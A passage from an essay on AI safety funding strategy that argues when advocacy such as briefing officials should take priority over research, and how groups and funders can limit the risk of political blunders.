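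A deadline can also push a group into a bad decision, so the group needs a rule for stopping that doesn't depend on its enthusiasm. Stopping if a significant minority of informed colleagues expects serious harm would be enough. The group should also publish the deadline or give it to a funder, because it could quietly move a private one.

### Research or advocacy?

The asymmetry argument started as a defence of doing research first, but very little of that defence remains in the narrower version. Most advocacy consists of meeting officials, commenting on drafts, giving evidence, and supporting modest bills written by others. Few of these are hard to reverse, many lose their value if they come late, and people learn to do them mainly by doing them, so the narrower version doesn't count against them.

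The argument doesn't support putting all research first either, only research that could answer a question about a particular step before someone has to decide whether to take it. A study of whether an audit rule would push developers abroad meets this test if a legislature is about to consider such a rule. A general survey of the risks of AI doesn't, however good it is, because no result would change what anyone does. Applying the test would move some of the money now spent on research to advocacy, and some to different research.

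Even the cautious funders of the past supported more advocacy than people remember. In the 2021 post where he described how little experts agreed, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy funded both research and advocacy for the few goals it considered clearly worth pursuing, including greater awareness of how hard it is to be sure that complex AI systems are safe. He sorted projects by how confident he was that the goal was good, so he treated advocacy for a clear goal differently from advocacy for an uncertain one.

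Someone who still wants a wider preference for research can argue that small risks add up. Suppose that thirty groups each start briefing officials, and that each has a 3% chance of a blunder that turns AI safety into one party's cause. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. This is a real concern that the four conditions don't cover, because they apply to one step at a time. But training, shared advice about which bills to avoid, and a habit of approaching both parties would reduce the 3% much more than years of strategy research would. If thirty groups is too many, they could also agree that ten of them will do the talking. Funders can insist on all of this now as a condition of funding.
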